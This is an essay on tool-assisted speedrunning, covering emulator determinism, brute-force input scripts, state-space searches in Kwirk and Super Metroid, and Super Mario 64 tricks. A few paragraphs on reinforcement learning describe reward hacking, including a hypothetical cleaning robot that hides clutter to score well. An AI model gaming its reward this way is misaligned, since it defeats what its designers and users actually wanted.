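# Human Insight and Machine Search in Tool-Assisted Speedrunning

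## How a tool-assisted speedrun is made and why search alone is not enough

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. Most speedrunners play live and call the result a real-time attack. A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a list of controller inputs that its maker, a TASer, has assembled one frame at a time in an emulator, a program that imitates a game console. A frame is one step of the game's clock, usually a thirtieth or a sixtieth of a second, and the game reads one set of inputs on each frame. TASVideos, the hobby's main archive, compares the finished file to a piano roll, the punched paper that makes a player piano play a tune. The game produces the same playthrough each time from the same list of inputs.

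Players of *Doom* were making tool-assisted runs by 1999. The practice reached a wider audience in 2003, when a video of someone named Morimoto finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes spread online without an explanation of how it was made. Many live speedrunners thought it was fraudulent, according to Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity*. Live and tool-assisted runs have had separate rankings since. TASers want to find out how fast a game can possibly be finished, and they do not claim to be good with a controller.

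A run follows a route, which is a plan of which places, items and tricks to use and in what order. Fast routes often depend on glitches, which are game behaviors the designers did not intend. The line between a glitch and a clever use of the ordinary rules is not always clear. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the hero moves faster walking backward than forward. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) counts this as a clever use of the rules, whereas slipping through a solid wall is a glitch. TASers find glitches and other tricks partly by hand and partly with programs that try inputs for them. How they split that work matters outside the hobby too, because AI systems also find unintended shortcuts, in games and elsewhere.

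### The same inputs, the same game

A TAS works only if the game is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs from the same starting point always lead to the same result. Many consoles have no outside source of randomness, as Linux Journal explains, even though enemies in their games may wander and items may seem to drop by chance. The game computes its "random" numbers by a fixed formula, and they change from one play to the next only because of what the player presses and when. The same presses at the same times from power-on therefore give the same game. This also holds on real hardware. In 2011 a hobbyist called micro500 fed a complete TAS of *Super Mario Bros.* into a real Nintendo console through its controller port.

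TASers call it a desync when the inputs and the game fall out of step. At a charity marathon in 2014, a run of the shooter *Gradius* desynced after about a minute, and a volcano soon destroyed the player's ship. In the forum thread *What actually breaks determinism?*, TASers list the usual causes: memory whose contents vary at power-on, emulators that split work across processor cores that finish in no fixed order, savestates that leave out part of the machine's state, and anything that reads the computer's clock. One contributor recommends giving the emulated machine nothing from outside except the player's inputs.

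### What the tools let a person do

A savestate is a snapshot of the whole machine that the TASer can reload to try again from the same moment. Frame advance moves the game forward one frame at a time, so reaction speed stops mattering. Memory watching displays the values the game is using, such as the character's exact position and speed, an enemy's remaining health, or the current state of the random-number formula. With these tools, a TASer saves, tries a jump, checks the speed, reloads, and tries the jump one frame later. The same method works for random events, because the random numbers depend on earlier inputs. A TASer who needs a rare item can reload and vary some harmless button press until the item drops.

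Making a tool-assisted speedrun is slow. Scott Buchanan, a *Super Mario 64* player better known as pannenkoek2012, sometimes spent up to 12 hours on a single movement and kept more than 20 spreadsheets of calculations, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games*. Late discoveries can also undo finished work. The TASVideos guide *Memory observing* warns that changing an early input in a finished file usually ruins everything after it, because the later inputs were made for a game state that no longer occurs.

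Many emulators also run scripts, small programs that can press buttons, read memory and reload savestates without a person at the keyboard.

### The task as an optimization problem

Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, a test of language-model agents as speedrunners, define a game by a set of states $S$, a finite set of inputs $A$ and a fixed start state $s_0$. Each input moves the game forward one frame. If $f$ is the rule that the game applies, then

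$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A run of $T$ frames is a list of inputs $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$, and $s_0$ and $a$ together determine the final state $s_T$. Hedges (2025), in *x Plays Pokémon, for Almost-Every x*, represents this as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each button press. The state has to include the current value of the random-number formula, because otherwise the same press from one state could lead to several others. In this graph, a TAS is a path, and the fastest possible TAS is a shortest path from $s_0$ to a state in which the player has won.

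A search needs two more things. One is the set $W$ of input lists that it may try. The other is an objective $J$, a value, usually one read from the game's memory, that the search should raise, lower or match. For a value to be lowered, the search looks for

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in W} J(s_T).$$

For a whole run, the value to minimize, $J$, is the number of frames before the ending. For a short segment, $T$ is fixed and $J$ might be the remaining distance to a ledge.

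The game and the emulator determine $f$. A person usually supplies the rest: the start (by making a savestate), the length $T$, the objective, and the limits on the inputs. TASers often state those limits as input windows, which are ranges of frames in which the search may press or release a given button. The computer then does the minimization.

### How large the input space is

Brute force means trying every input list within stated limits. Suppose there are no limits, and $W$ contains every list. A single button is either up or down on each frame, so 30 frames allow

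$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

lists, a figure that Bobo the King, in *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, rounds to a billion. At 60 frames a second, playing them all at normal speed would take 17 years. An emulator running a thousand times faster would need about six days, which sounds manageable until one asks for 40 frames instead of 30. Then the fast emulator needs 23 years.

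Real controllers are much worse. The Nintendo 64 controller has 14 buttons, so each frame allows $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations, and 30 frames, one second of *Super Mario 64*, allow

$$16{,}384^{30} = 2^{420},$$

a number with 127 digits. A machine that tried a quintillion lists a second would need roughly $10^{101}$ years. And this leaves out the analog stick, which has up to 65,536 positions. Counting those, a single frame offers $2^{30}$ inputs, as many as one button gives over 30 frames.

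Bobo the King points out that nearly all of these lists are silly, because they have the button tapped on and off to no effect, when a player who wants Mario to run right just holds right. If a person allows only one press and one release of the button within the 30 frames, 465 of the billion lists remain. Bobo the King's script works this way, and its worked example, a wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, needs only 780 attempts. But $W$ may no longer contain the best answer. If the trick needs two quick taps, a search limited to one will never find it.

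Players also use "brute force" loosely, for programs that press buttons at random. The user of one such program, Basic Bot, sets how likely each button press is, and the program tries random inputs until some condition is met. In *How can I use Basic Bot effectively?*, ShilohPell describes running it for hours, through hundreds of thousands of attempts, without ever getting over a low wall. A forum moderator replied that such bots help only over spans of a few seconds at most, for instance to get a good random drop from an enemy. Software testers use a more refined kind of program, the fuzzer, which feeds many varied inputs to software and keeps those that reach new states so that later attempts can build on them.

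A search that keeps track of states has less to explore than the number of input lists suggests, because different lists often lead to the same state. Turning a *Tetris* piece twice clockwise often leaves the game in the same state as turning it twice counterclockwise, and the fire button in *Space Invaders* does nothing while a shot is in the air. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, counted the first million distinct states reachable in each of 103 games. The games accept between 3 and 18 different inputs per frame, but in the median game the number of new states grew by a factor of only 1.19 per frame. At that rate, frame 30 brings about 185 new states, while a game with 18 inputs has more than $10^{37}$ input lists of that length. The growth is still exponential, and if the rate held for one minute of play, the number of new states per frame would pass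 $10^{270}$.

The Game Boy puzzle game *Kwirk* shows how far a search can get if it recognizes states it has already reached. The player pushes blocks into holes to reach an exit. *Submission #8905* (Deadcode, 2024) describes a program that explores every position reachable from the start of a level in order of time and discards duplicates, so the first route it finds to the exit is a fastest one. It solved 25 of the 30 levels. On level 3-6, it beat the best earlier solution by 463 frames, almost eight seconds, but it took 130 days of computing and up to 163 terabytes of disk. Deadcode estimates that level 3-9 would take 10 to 20 years on the same hardware. *Kwirk* must be close to the best case for this kind of search, because it has a small board, few moves and almost no physics.

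So those 25 levels are unusual in having a known best time. To prove a run optimal, Fujinuma and colleagues note, one needs either an argument that so many frames are unavoidable or an exhaustive search of everything reachable. For most games nobody has either, and a record shows only that the best time is no slower. Hedges adds that the shortest list of inputs that wins from every possible state is NP-hard to find, meaning that no known method stays fast as the game grows. This is not quite a TASer's problem, since a TASer has one fixed start. From a fixed start, the method that worked for *Kwirk* takes time roughly in proportion to the number of states. The trouble is the number. A savestate of *Pokémon Sapphire* takes up about a megabyte, or 8 million bits, which allows up to $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ states. (Hedges's own estimate puts the number of states at 8 million, which looks like a slip: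 that is the number of bits.)

### Six jobs

Even in *Kwirk*, where exhaustive search worked so well, search was one of several jobs. Six of these are worth separating because people and programs can divide them in different ways.

1. Choosing the goal. Speedrunning communities do this by agreeing on categories. "Any%" asks only that the player reach the ending, by any means, while "Glitchless" bans glitches. For *Kwirk* the goal was to clear all 30 levels in the least time.

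2. Having the idea. *Kwirk* offers a slanted view and a view from above. Choosing the view from above costs one extra frame in the menu, and Deadcode first took to it because it was nicer to watch. It turned out that a block drops into a hole in 28 frames in this view and 36 in the other. The change accounts for about 13.5 of the 30 seconds by which the run beat its predecessor. The search could not have found it, since the view was not among the things it varied.

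3. Writing the objective. Deadcode's program minimizes frames. A player might equally care about the number of steps, and the two need not agree.

4. Limiting the inputs. An optional filter discards positions in which a block touches walls on two sides. On level 3-7 it cut the search from about nine hours to a little over two. Deadcode left it off for level 3-6, for fear of throwing out a valid solution without noticing.

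5. Running the search. This is the computer's job, although Deadcode spent months nursing it through a power brownout, disks that dropped out and a damaged file system that forced a restart from scratch.

6. Judging the result. The program searches a model of *Kwirk*, and the model is not perfect. In an earlier run of level 3-8, one step takes two frames less than the model predicts, and Deadcode has not worked out why. "Optimal" here means optimal in the model, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

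*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as training an agent by repeated trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The designer still chooses the goal and writes the objective, which is now the reward, but nobody has to supply an idea for how to reach it, and the agent can usually press any buttons at any time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for what to press in whatever situation arises, whereas a TAS is a fixed list of inputs.

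In a deterministic game, a memorized input sequence can be hard to tell from learned skill by score alone. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested a program called the Brute, which replays the best input sequence it has found with an occasional random change. It outscored both learning methods on two of five Atari games. On *Asterix* it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learned from the screen. When the game was changed to repeat the previous input instead of accepting the new one a quarter of the time, the Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123. A TAS would fare no better than the Brute under those conditions, which is why TASers work so hard to keep games deterministic.

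Reward hacking is scoring highly on the stated reward in a way that its designer did not want. Dharna and colleagues trace it to either a reward that captures the designer's wishes badly or an environment that fails to enforce limits the designer took for granted. Their example of the first is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might therefore hide things in the wrong cabinets. The robot's owner would consider this a failure, but a similar exploit in a TAS is a success if the category allows it, because the TASer wants to reach the ending in the fewest frames, whether or not the game's designers intended the method.

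## Two small searches: a wall jump and a boss fight

A search that covers a second or two of play is small enough to examine in full. Around 2014, Bobo the King posted a script for one on the TASVideos forum, in *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*. Its worked example is a wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, a glitch in which Mario kicks off a wall in mid-air and rises a second time. TASers already knew the trick well, but Bobo the King pretends not to know how to do it and lets the script find the timing.

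### A wall jump in 780 attempts

The script starts from a savestate near the end of the first level, with a wall to Mario's left. A person contributes only this savestate and a few settings to the search.

The game stores Mario's vertical position at memory address 0x00CE as a number that goes down when Mario goes up, so the script's objective is to minimize it. An ordinary running jump brings the number down to 93, so Bobo the King enters 93 as the benchmark that an attempt must beat to count as an improvement.

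Then the script needs the length of an attempt. Mario takes about 30 frames to reach the top of a jump, so two jumps take about 60, and another 30 for a run-up bring the total to about 90. This estimate is rough, but the length matters because, when the script minimizes a value, it reads the address only once, at the end of each attempt. With attempts of 150 frames, Mario could do a perfect wall jump and be back on the ground by the time the script reads the address.

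The buttons take the most thought. The user lists them as events, each with an input window:

| Event | Frames allowed | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Left | 0 | 1 |
| Hold B (run) | 0 | 1 |
| Press A (jump) | 18 to 32 | 15 |
| Release A | 18 to 30 frames after the press | 13 |
| Press A again | 59 to 62 | 4 |

The number of attempts is the product of the choices:

$$1 \times 1 \times 15 \times 13 \times 4 = 780.$$

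Bobo the King found the windows by playing. A few tries showed that Mario needs about 20 frames of running to reach the wall, and that if he jumps after frame 30 he hits it while still rising. Adding two frames on either side guards against a bad estimate but makes the search 1.4 times longer. Mario touches the wall at about frame 59, so the window for the second press opens then. Frames have to be counted carefully because the emulator starts a script one frame after loading it, and a window of only four frames leaves little room for an off-by-one error.

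At normal speed the 780 attempts take about 20 minutes, and with the emulator running flat out they take a minute or two. On screen, Mario runs at the wall and jumps again and again, a little differently each time. The best attempt leaves the address at 13, which is 80 units higher than the running jump. (Twenty of the 780 attempts are duds. In those, the release comes no earlier than the second press, so the button never goes up.)

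Now take the limits away. The Nintendo controller has eight buttons, so the same 90 frames allow

$$2^{8 \times 90} = 2^{720} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{216}$$

input lists. Even if Mario holds Left and B throughout and only the jump button is free, there are $2^{90}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$. The script gets through roughly ten attempts a second. At that pace the jump button alone would take four quintillion years.

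The limits do their work in two very unequal steps. Suppose the user says only that Mario presses jump, lets go, and presses it again, at any three moments in the 90 frames. That leaves

$$\binom{90}{3} = 117{,}480$$

lists, which the script could try in a little over three hours. The windows then cut 117,480 to 780. So the careful measuring of frames saves an afternoon, while the plain idea of pressing jump twice removes a factor of about $10^{22}$.

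Bobo the King also admits a mistake. The benchmark was at first 110, the best that Mario can do from a standing jump, and Bobo the King had finished much of the example before noticing that a running jump already reaches 93. The mistake would have been harmless here, because the script replaces the benchmark whenever it finds something better and keeps going to the end. But the script has another mode, in which the user sets a threshold and the script finds the fastest way past it, checking the address on every frame. A running jump passes 110 on its way up, before any wall jump could begin, so with a threshold of 110 the script would have reported an ordinary jump as its answer, a small example of reward hacking.

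### What the user has to know

Everyone already knows this trick, but Bobo the King says the script would work just as well for one that nobody has confirmed. Two TASers, NxCy and Baxter, were well into a run of *Yoshi's Island* when wall jumps turned up in the game, and they had to redo much of their work. According to Bobo the King, with the script and a suspicion that a wall jump was possible, they could have found one in minutes.

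This seems right as a claim about computing time. The count above suggests that even a vague notion would be enough. Someone who suspects only that a second press of the jump button near a wall might do something could search wide windows and have the answer by the evening. They would still have to choose a wall, find the address for height, and think of pressing jump in mid-air, where the button normally does nothing.

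NxCy and Baxter apparently lacked the idea, and the script does not supply it. A TASer can imagine any number of tricks that a game might allow by accident, and testing each would require its own savestate, address and pattern of buttons. A failed search also doesn't prove that a trick is impossible. The script prints "No improvement found!" whenever nothing beats the benchmark, even if the user has described the trick wrongly. If a game allowed wall jumps only after the player let go of the direction button, a search that held the button throughout would find nothing, and its user might well conclude that the game has no wall jump.

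BadPotato, replying in the same thread, suggested a library of common patterns, such as jumping off a wall, slipping through one, or hitting a boss on the frame its invincibility ends. This would make hunches easier to test, because a TASer could try the same patterns in every new game. BadPotato added that a custom bot would often be better because it is more flexible.

The best evidence that the script is useful comes from improving a known solution, not from finding an unknown trick. CoolKirby, who was making a TAS of a Nintendo game, already had a working solution and wanted a faster one. CoolKirby set the script to reach a certain memory value and let it run through 2,221 attempts, which took less than half an hour. The result was six frames faster than CoolKirby had managed by hand.

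Another user, r57shell, had a problem that looks just as small. The goal was to move a character as fast as possible into a range a couple of units wide, from which it could slip through a wall. Walking and jumping accelerate the character differently, and the length of a jump depends on how long the player holds the button. Bobo the King first thought that the script could not aim for a range, then realized that it could if the user wrote a short function that returns 1 when the position is inside the range and 0 otherwise, and told the script to reach 1. The objective was therefore easy to state, but r57shell did not know how many times to press and release Left and Right, and gave up, saying it would take centuries.

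That estimate holds up. If each of the three buttons is pressed and released once during one second of play, or 60 frames, each has 1,770 possible timings, and the three together have about 5.5 billion. Trying them all at ten attempts a second would take about 17 years. If each button can be pressed twice, the search would take about 370 million years. The wall jump is easier to search because the user could specify the number of presses in advance.

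Part of the difficulty is that the script replays every attempt from the beginning and does not detect when two different lists of presses have put the character in the same place at the same speed. A program like the one that solved most of *Kwirk*, which discards states it has already reached, would probably need far less time for r57shell's task, since a character's position and speed can take only a limited number of values. r57shell suggested a milder fix, which is to make savestates partway through so that attempts with the same opening share it. Bobo the King later agreed that leaving out these savestates was a glaring inefficiency, but was too tired of the project to fix it. They would have cut the work for the wall jump by a little over 60 percent. Most of the remaining work would be the last 30 or so frames of each attempt, after the final press, which no two attempts share.

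The thread also shows the approach's limits. One user asked about the Nintendo DS, whose touchscreen the emulator divides into 256 by 193 points. Another worked out that these 49,408 possible touches per frame are a bit worse than adding 15 more buttons. Bobo the King answered that the script suits problems where the player knows what to press but not when, or "known space, unknown time". The reverse problem, a touch at a known moment in an unknown place, would need a separate script. If the player knew neither the moment nor the place, the search would no longer be small.

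### Random presses and general scores

Basic Bot, which comes with the emulator BizHawk and presses buttons at random, needs much less from its user: a savestate, a length, one or more memory values to judge by, and a weight for each button (the chance of pressing it on any given frame). Bobo the King compared the two tools in the thread started by ShilohPell, whose bot could not get over a low wall. Given unlimited time, Basic Bot will find the best possible input for any game, but in practice it can handle only "maybe ten frames". Bobo the King's own script can handle several seconds but can miss the best input.

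The weights explain most of the difference. ShilohPell complained that the tool seems to want a guess such as pressing jump 15 percent of the time. Suppose the wall requires a jump with the button down for 20 frames in a row. At a weight of 15 percent, the chance that this happens from a given frame is

$$0.15^{20} \approx 3 \times 10^{-17},$$

or about one in 30 quadrillion. At 90 percent it is about one in eight, but then the button is hardly ever up, and most moves that need a release at the right moment are out of reach. A weight can express how often a button should be down. It cannot express "hold it for a while, then let go", which is nearly all that a human player would want to say about jumping.

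The objection doesn't apply to random drops, which such bots handle best. If any change of input gives a new random number, senseless presses work as well as sensible ones. In a tool-assisted run of *Super Metroid* on TASVideos, the TASer Sniq collects five missile refills from one group of enemies, which has a probability of about 72 in 10,000. If every try were a fresh draw, a bot would need about 140 tries on average. At the end of the thread, someone asks whether Basic Bot can press a button, reload, and press it one frame later. That search covers a single window in a few dozen attempts at most, and is much closer to Bobo the King's method than to random pressing.

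In the forum thread *Programming a brute-force bot (that's useful for a TAS)*, Bisqwit describes an older bot for *Rockman*, the Japanese name of *Mega Man*, that tried to make a defeated enemy drop a weapon refill. It generated random input within limits that Bisqwit had worked out beforehand. Rockman moved left and right, with a preference for right. He jumped once or twice, and the bot held the button for a number of frames each time, because pressing it ten times a second makes no sense. He fired at most two extra shots, at any moment, and one shot had to go to the right, where the enemy was. The bot started again if Rockman fell into a pit, took damage, killed the enemy without getting the refill or made it drop out of reach, and in any case after 50 frames.

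Bisqwit acknowledged that a bot built on a flawed understanding would be flawed too and would not reach the goal. The bot made around 20 attempts a second, and each new use required writing more C++ inside the emulator's source code. Other users wanted a general tool that did the same job without programming. Bisqwit did not think this was possible, since the cases so far had been hard enough to express even in C++.

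Forum members kept returning to the idea of a general tool, which took two forms. Some years before replying to Bobo the King, BadPotato proposed the simplest version in the thread *Lua Brute Force Bot*, named for a scripting language that many emulators support. BadPotato's program would start at power-on and try every possible input to reach a given memory value within a frame limit, so the result would have to be the best possible time. BadPotato counted 4,227 button combinations per frame for a PlayStation controller and guessed that a long game would take some weeks of computing, while others estimated billions of weeks. Even the count of 4,227 was far too low, since 16 buttons that can each be up or down give 65,536 combinations.

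The more interesting proposal was to score partial progress, so that a program could drop bad attempts and build on good ones. One participant, ntclark, had done this for *Super Punch-Out!!* with branch and bound, a method that abandons a line of play once it cannot beat the best one found so far. It worked because fights are short and ntclark wrote rules specific to that game. ntclark suspected that any brute-force technique would have to be just as specific.

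marzojr thought that a genetic algorithm could go further. Start with a recording that finishes a level, make 100 or 200 copies with small random changes, rank them, keep the best 20 to 40, make new copies of those, and repeat. Warp, another regular, saw no point in this: the reason for using a bot is to get a frame-perfect result, and a merely good one can come from a person. marzojr had two answers. The search for a perfect result will never finish, so nobody will ever be able to say how far short the good one falls. And a program that tries strange inputs might stumble on tricks that no person would think of, which a TASer could then study and use properly.

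Marzojr's last point has some merit, but it runs into an objection from the same post to methods that discard unpromising lines of play. A player might spend ten times as long on one stretch of a level to make it possible to skip the rest. Any search that rewards quick progress through that stretch will discard the attempt long before it reaches the skip. Another participant added that fixed checkpoints have the same defect, since the fastest route may never pass them, and that a copy with an excellent new trick could die out because it did badly somewhere else.

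The same problem appeared in practice with a bot for *Super Mario World*, which at first ran to the right and jumped at random. It got stuck at the start of a level, running back and forth. A forum member had suggested making its score as general as possible, using criteria such as having the feather that lets Mario fly, being in flight, being in water, and having gone through a particular pipe. The last criterion applies to only one pipe in one level, and such lists usually seem to become that specific.

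Two of the proposals in *Lua Brute Force Bot* avoided the problem. One was to start a genetic algorithm from the TASer's best attempt and have it work only on short goals, such as getting as close as possible to the next pipe. A person would then choose the next goal. This does without a general score and leaves the planning to people, much as Bobo the King's script does.

The other came from a user called Potato Stomper, who said they knew nothing about programming. They suggested having a bot jump at the flagpole that ends a *Mario* level thousands of times, varying each jump slightly. Normally the flag comes down and the screen goes black after a known number of frames. If the flag stays up, or the screen goes black too soon, the bot reports it. Players had found a flagpole glitch by then, and Potato Stomper thought that a bot like this might have found it sooner. Nobody needs to have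 the trick in mind, but somebody has to describe what normally happens, which takes far less imagination than a new trick but has to be done again for each place in each game. Of all the ideas on the forum, this one comes closest to not needing the notion that Bobo the King took for granted.

### Mother Brain's neck

In the wall jump, pressing the button one frame earlier or later usually changes Mario's path only a little, so a person can home in on the right timing by hand, and the script mainly spares them tedious work. A person can't home in on the timing this way for the final boss of *Super Metroid*, a 1994 Super Nintendo game.

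The boss is Mother Brain, a huge creature with a long neck, and the heroine, Samus, cannot simply shoot her until she dies. Juba (2013), in *Moments*, describes how Mother Brain nearly kills Samus before a young Metroid, one of the creatures the series is named after, rescues her and gives her the weapon she needs. The player can still move Samus while the Metroid is draining Mother Brain. Sniq's notes on TASVideos explain that precise bomb jumps and wall jumps at this point push Mother Brain's head as far left as it will go, which makes her sit down sooner and shortens the wait.

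In an August 2025 Hacker News discussion of *Optimizing our way through Metroid* (2025), an article by the software-testing company Antithesis, NobodyNada described a search for better movements. The site frontpage has a copy of the comments. According to NobodyNada, the neck follows a pattern that is simple in concept but very chaotic, and Samus's vertical movement influences it. The neck's position during the scene can make a difference of about seven seconds, which is a lot in a game that Sniq finishes in just under 36 minutes.

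Chaotic here means that a tiny difference soon becomes a large one. Suppose a difference in the neck's position doubles every eight frames. A one-pixel difference would then grow to 256 pixels, the full width of the screen, in 64 frames, or about a second. If Samus jumped one frame later, the head could end up on the other side. Someone working by hand therefore can't assume that the right answer is close to a near miss. But the game is still deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same neck movement, even though it is hard to predict. This suits a program that tries many movements and keeps the best.

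Before the search, the tool-assisted fight relied on a complicated series of movements that TASers had developed through long trial and error. The best sequences that a live player could perform were several seconds slower. NobodyNada wrote a program to search the fight's state space, the set of situations it can get into, for the best patterns of movement, and published the code as mbsim. Judging by its name, the program seems to simulate the fight instead of running the whole game in an emulator. If so, the caveat about *Kwirk* applies here too, and the results hold only as far as the simulation matches the game.

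Working with several speedrunners, NobodyNada used it to find two sequences. People can perform the first one live, and it is as fast as the old tool-assisted fight. The second is a new tool-assisted sequence that is 41 frames faster.

The sequence for live players is the larger of the two gains, since it closed a gap of several seconds. The 41 frames saved in the tool-assisted fight come to about two thirds of a second, or a tenth of the seven seconds at stake, so years of trial and error by hand had got the TASers most of the way, even against a chaotic opponent. By the standards of the hobby, 41 frames is still a lot. In Sniq's notes on possible improvements to that 36-minute run from 2018, the largest quantified saving is about 30 frames. In the notes to a later run that collects every item, also on TASVideos, Sniq thanks a player by name for finding a way to save three frames in the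 handling of Mother Brain's head. It is unclear from the comment which tool-assisted fight NobodyNada's program beat, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

Before the program could start, people had to know that the position of the neck affects the length of the scene, and that Samus's vertical movement affects the neck. The old tool-assisted fight already relied on both facts. They determined what to measure and which inputs to vary, and left the program a small part of one fight to explore. NobodyNada called the work far less sophisticated than what Antithesis does with whole games, and mentioned having heard of similar searches for *Super Mario 64*, where the best-known program is Scattershot.

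It is harder to tell from NobodyNada's short account what the speedrunners contributed, but the live sequence must have required some human judgment. A program can easily rank sequences by speed. To find one that a person can perform under pressure, several minutes from a personal record, a search needs either a rule that approximates human judgment or someone to look through its results. One reader of the comment had already come across the new sequence and wondered where it came from.

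Sniq's run also saves time in the same fight by having Samus release a stored burst of speed just before Mother Brain's rainbow-colored beam connects, which overrides the stun that normally follows. A search over vertical movement alone would never have found this trick or the arbitrary code execution glitch, which other *Super Metroid* runs use to reach the ending without fighting Mother Brain. That glitch makes the game run data that the player has arranged as if it were program code.

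## Super Mario 64 without the jump button

Speedrunners knew which of Samus's movements affect Mother Brain's neck, so they could use a program for the rest. In the A Button Challenge, players try to finish *Super Mario 64* (1996) with as few presses as possible of A, the jump button, and they have often had nothing to give a program because nobody could think of any way to avoid a press. Players began the challenge in the early 2000s, according to Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game's inner workings. They keep separate counts for collecting all 120 of the game's stars and for collecting 70, the number needed to open the final level. Ordinary speedrunners skip most of the stars with backward long jumps, which need A. By the time Rock Paper Shotgun interviewed Buchanan, he and his fellow TASers had cut the 120-star count from 118 presses to 32.

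Players also count half presses. Some moves only require the player to be holding A, so a press made earlier for another purpose can be enough.

Without the A button, Mario can gain little height. He can still dive, punch, kick, bounce off enemies and touch lava, which throws him into the air. Everything else depends on quirks of the game, which people have usually found by thinking about how it works. One star, for example, hangs above a town where the water rises and falls. In a video description that Kotaku Australia quotes, Buchanan explained that the water's level when Mario leaves the town becomes the middle of its cycle on his next visit, so leaving at high water every time raises it a little further. The game stores the level as a 16-bit number, which wraps from 32,767 to −32,768. Buchanan guessed that water at the very top of this range would flip between the highest and lowest levels.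 He confirmed this by hacking the game before raising the water through legitimate play, which let Mario swim up to the star.

A search that rewards quick progress would probably have dropped this plan early, because every trip in and out of the town except the last looks like a waste of time.

### One press in the Fire Sea

Bowser in the Fire Sea is a lava level that every run has to pass through. By 2010, bobmario511 had completed it with a single A press, according to a news article on Ukikipedia. The press gets Mario past a green pole in the middle of the level. On the TASVideos forum, one player wondered whether a known glitch at the pole would work without A. Nahoc thought it probably wouldn't, because the glitch depends on grabbing a ceiling, which takes an A press. Nahoc had been looking for a way through the level without A since that morning and hadn't found one.

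Two ideas looked promising for a while. Remote lava boosting lets Mario bounce off lava from any height, as long as a floor and a ceiling lie close together above it. The geometry of the Fire Sea ruled this out by one unit of distance (Mario covers up to 48 units in a single frame of a long jump). In 2018 players found a way to make some of the level's platforms rise by themselves, but it took about three days and worked only on the Virtual Console, Nintendo's emulator for the Wii.

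### Storing speed in a bully

A TASer called bad_boot and Kehne, the programmer in Buchanan's group, had an older four-step plan. It uses one of the level's bullies, enemies that shove Mario and that he can shove back, to get enough speed for the climb.

Mario first bumps into the bully repeatedly, adding a little to its speed each time. The game sets no sensible limit on the speed it can build up. Once the bully has enough, one collision transfers all of that speed back to Mario. Players called the idea Bully Battery.

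The collision puts Mario into a bonk, the recoil after hitting something. A bonk wipes out his speed on the next frame, so he has to leave that state at once. Entering water would end the bonk, but the level has none.

The other way out of a bonk is a squish cancel. When a floor and a ceiling are very close together, one of them very steep and one part of a movable object, the game begins to squash Mario but then pushes him out. According to the notes to a later run on TASVideos, he is then standing idle but keeps his speed. bad_boot discovered the technique while looking for a solution to the Fire Sea, where the right combination of surfaces exists under some tilting pyramids near the start.

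Last, Mario uses platform displacement to turn his horizontal speed into height. Ukikipedia's article does not explain the mechanics, but presumably the game moves Mario along with the platform he is standing on, so a tilt lifts him more the farther he is from its center, as on a seesaw. At 10,000 units from the center, a one-degree tilt would raise him by about 175 units.

A search would have the same problem here as with the town's water, because it would have to charge a bully for no visible benefit and then hit it at a specific spot under a particular pyramid.

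### The disproof and what it missed

The plan seemed to fail at the squish cancel. To be squashed between the pyramid's surfaces, Mario apparently had to be at a height where the game would snap him up onto the pyramid's floor, and by landing there he would lose the speed he had just gained. The players looked for a way around this but found none.

Players later discovered that a ceiling with no floor above it allows a squish cancel anywhere along its height. This prompted a second investigation, which also failed, because the pyramids have no such ceiling.

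Then, one April, probably in 2019, Kehne noticed a gap in the disproof. (The article is undated, but it gives 4:20.77 as the fastest time for the whole game, and by the dates in the TASVideos notes that time stood between June and November 2019.) In each frame, the game divides Mario's speed by four and moves him in four quarter-frames, and according to its resource page on TASVideos it checks for collisions at each of them. A proof that follows Mario only from one frame to the next therefore misses three positions where something might happen. Kehne's revised plan uses one or more of these to get the squish without the fatal landing.

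Another trick, the clock punch, shows in more detail what quarter-frames can do. It comes from the fastest run of the whole game, where Mario punches beside a clock to turn stored speed into forward speed. If the punch hits the wall, he recoils and loses everything. The game decides whether it hits by testing a point 50 units in front of him, and the punch connects if that point is within 5 units of the wall. If Mario is $d$ units from the wall and faces it at an angle $\Delta\theta$ away from head-on, the punch misses only when

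$$d > 5 + 50\cos\Delta\theta.$$

In the run, Mario faces the wall almost squarely, so he has to be about 55 units away for his punch to miss it. But he is moving toward the wall at nearly 400 units per frame, and it holds him at 50. He gets the extra distance from the corner. On each quarter-frame, the game checks only the point Mario is heading for, and it tests the side wall before the wall ahead. That point is so deep inside the wall ahead that the game detects no collision with the side wall, and the wall ahead then pushes the point back out. Mario ends the frame where the side wall would normally not let him stand. At the start of the next frame, the side wall pushes him away just far enough for the punch to miss.

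TASers had been using this punch for some time without knowing why it worked. When sonicpacker, one of the run's makers, could not reproduce the best earlier version, Kehne also failed to, and decided out of frustration to work out the mechanism. Kehne's analysis gives the lowest speed at which the side wall pushes Mario far enough, and the highest speed at which he doesn't go straight through the wall ahead by moving more than 100 units in one quarter-frame:

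$$v_{\min} = \frac{103\,(\cos\Delta\theta - 0.9)}{\sin\Delta\theta}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{400}{\cos\Delta\theta}.$$

A smaller angle is better because Mario can use more of the stick's push to gain speed. The game divides a circle into 65,536 units, and the best earlier punch used an angle of 320 units, which requires a speed of at least 334.2. The run uses an angle of 272, which requires a speed between 393.7 and 400.1. The next smaller angle, 256, would require 418.4, which is over the limit. The analysis saved only one frame, but it also showed that nobody needs to look for a better angle. An exhaustive search could have shown this for this corner, but it would not have explained why.

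### A faster copy of the game

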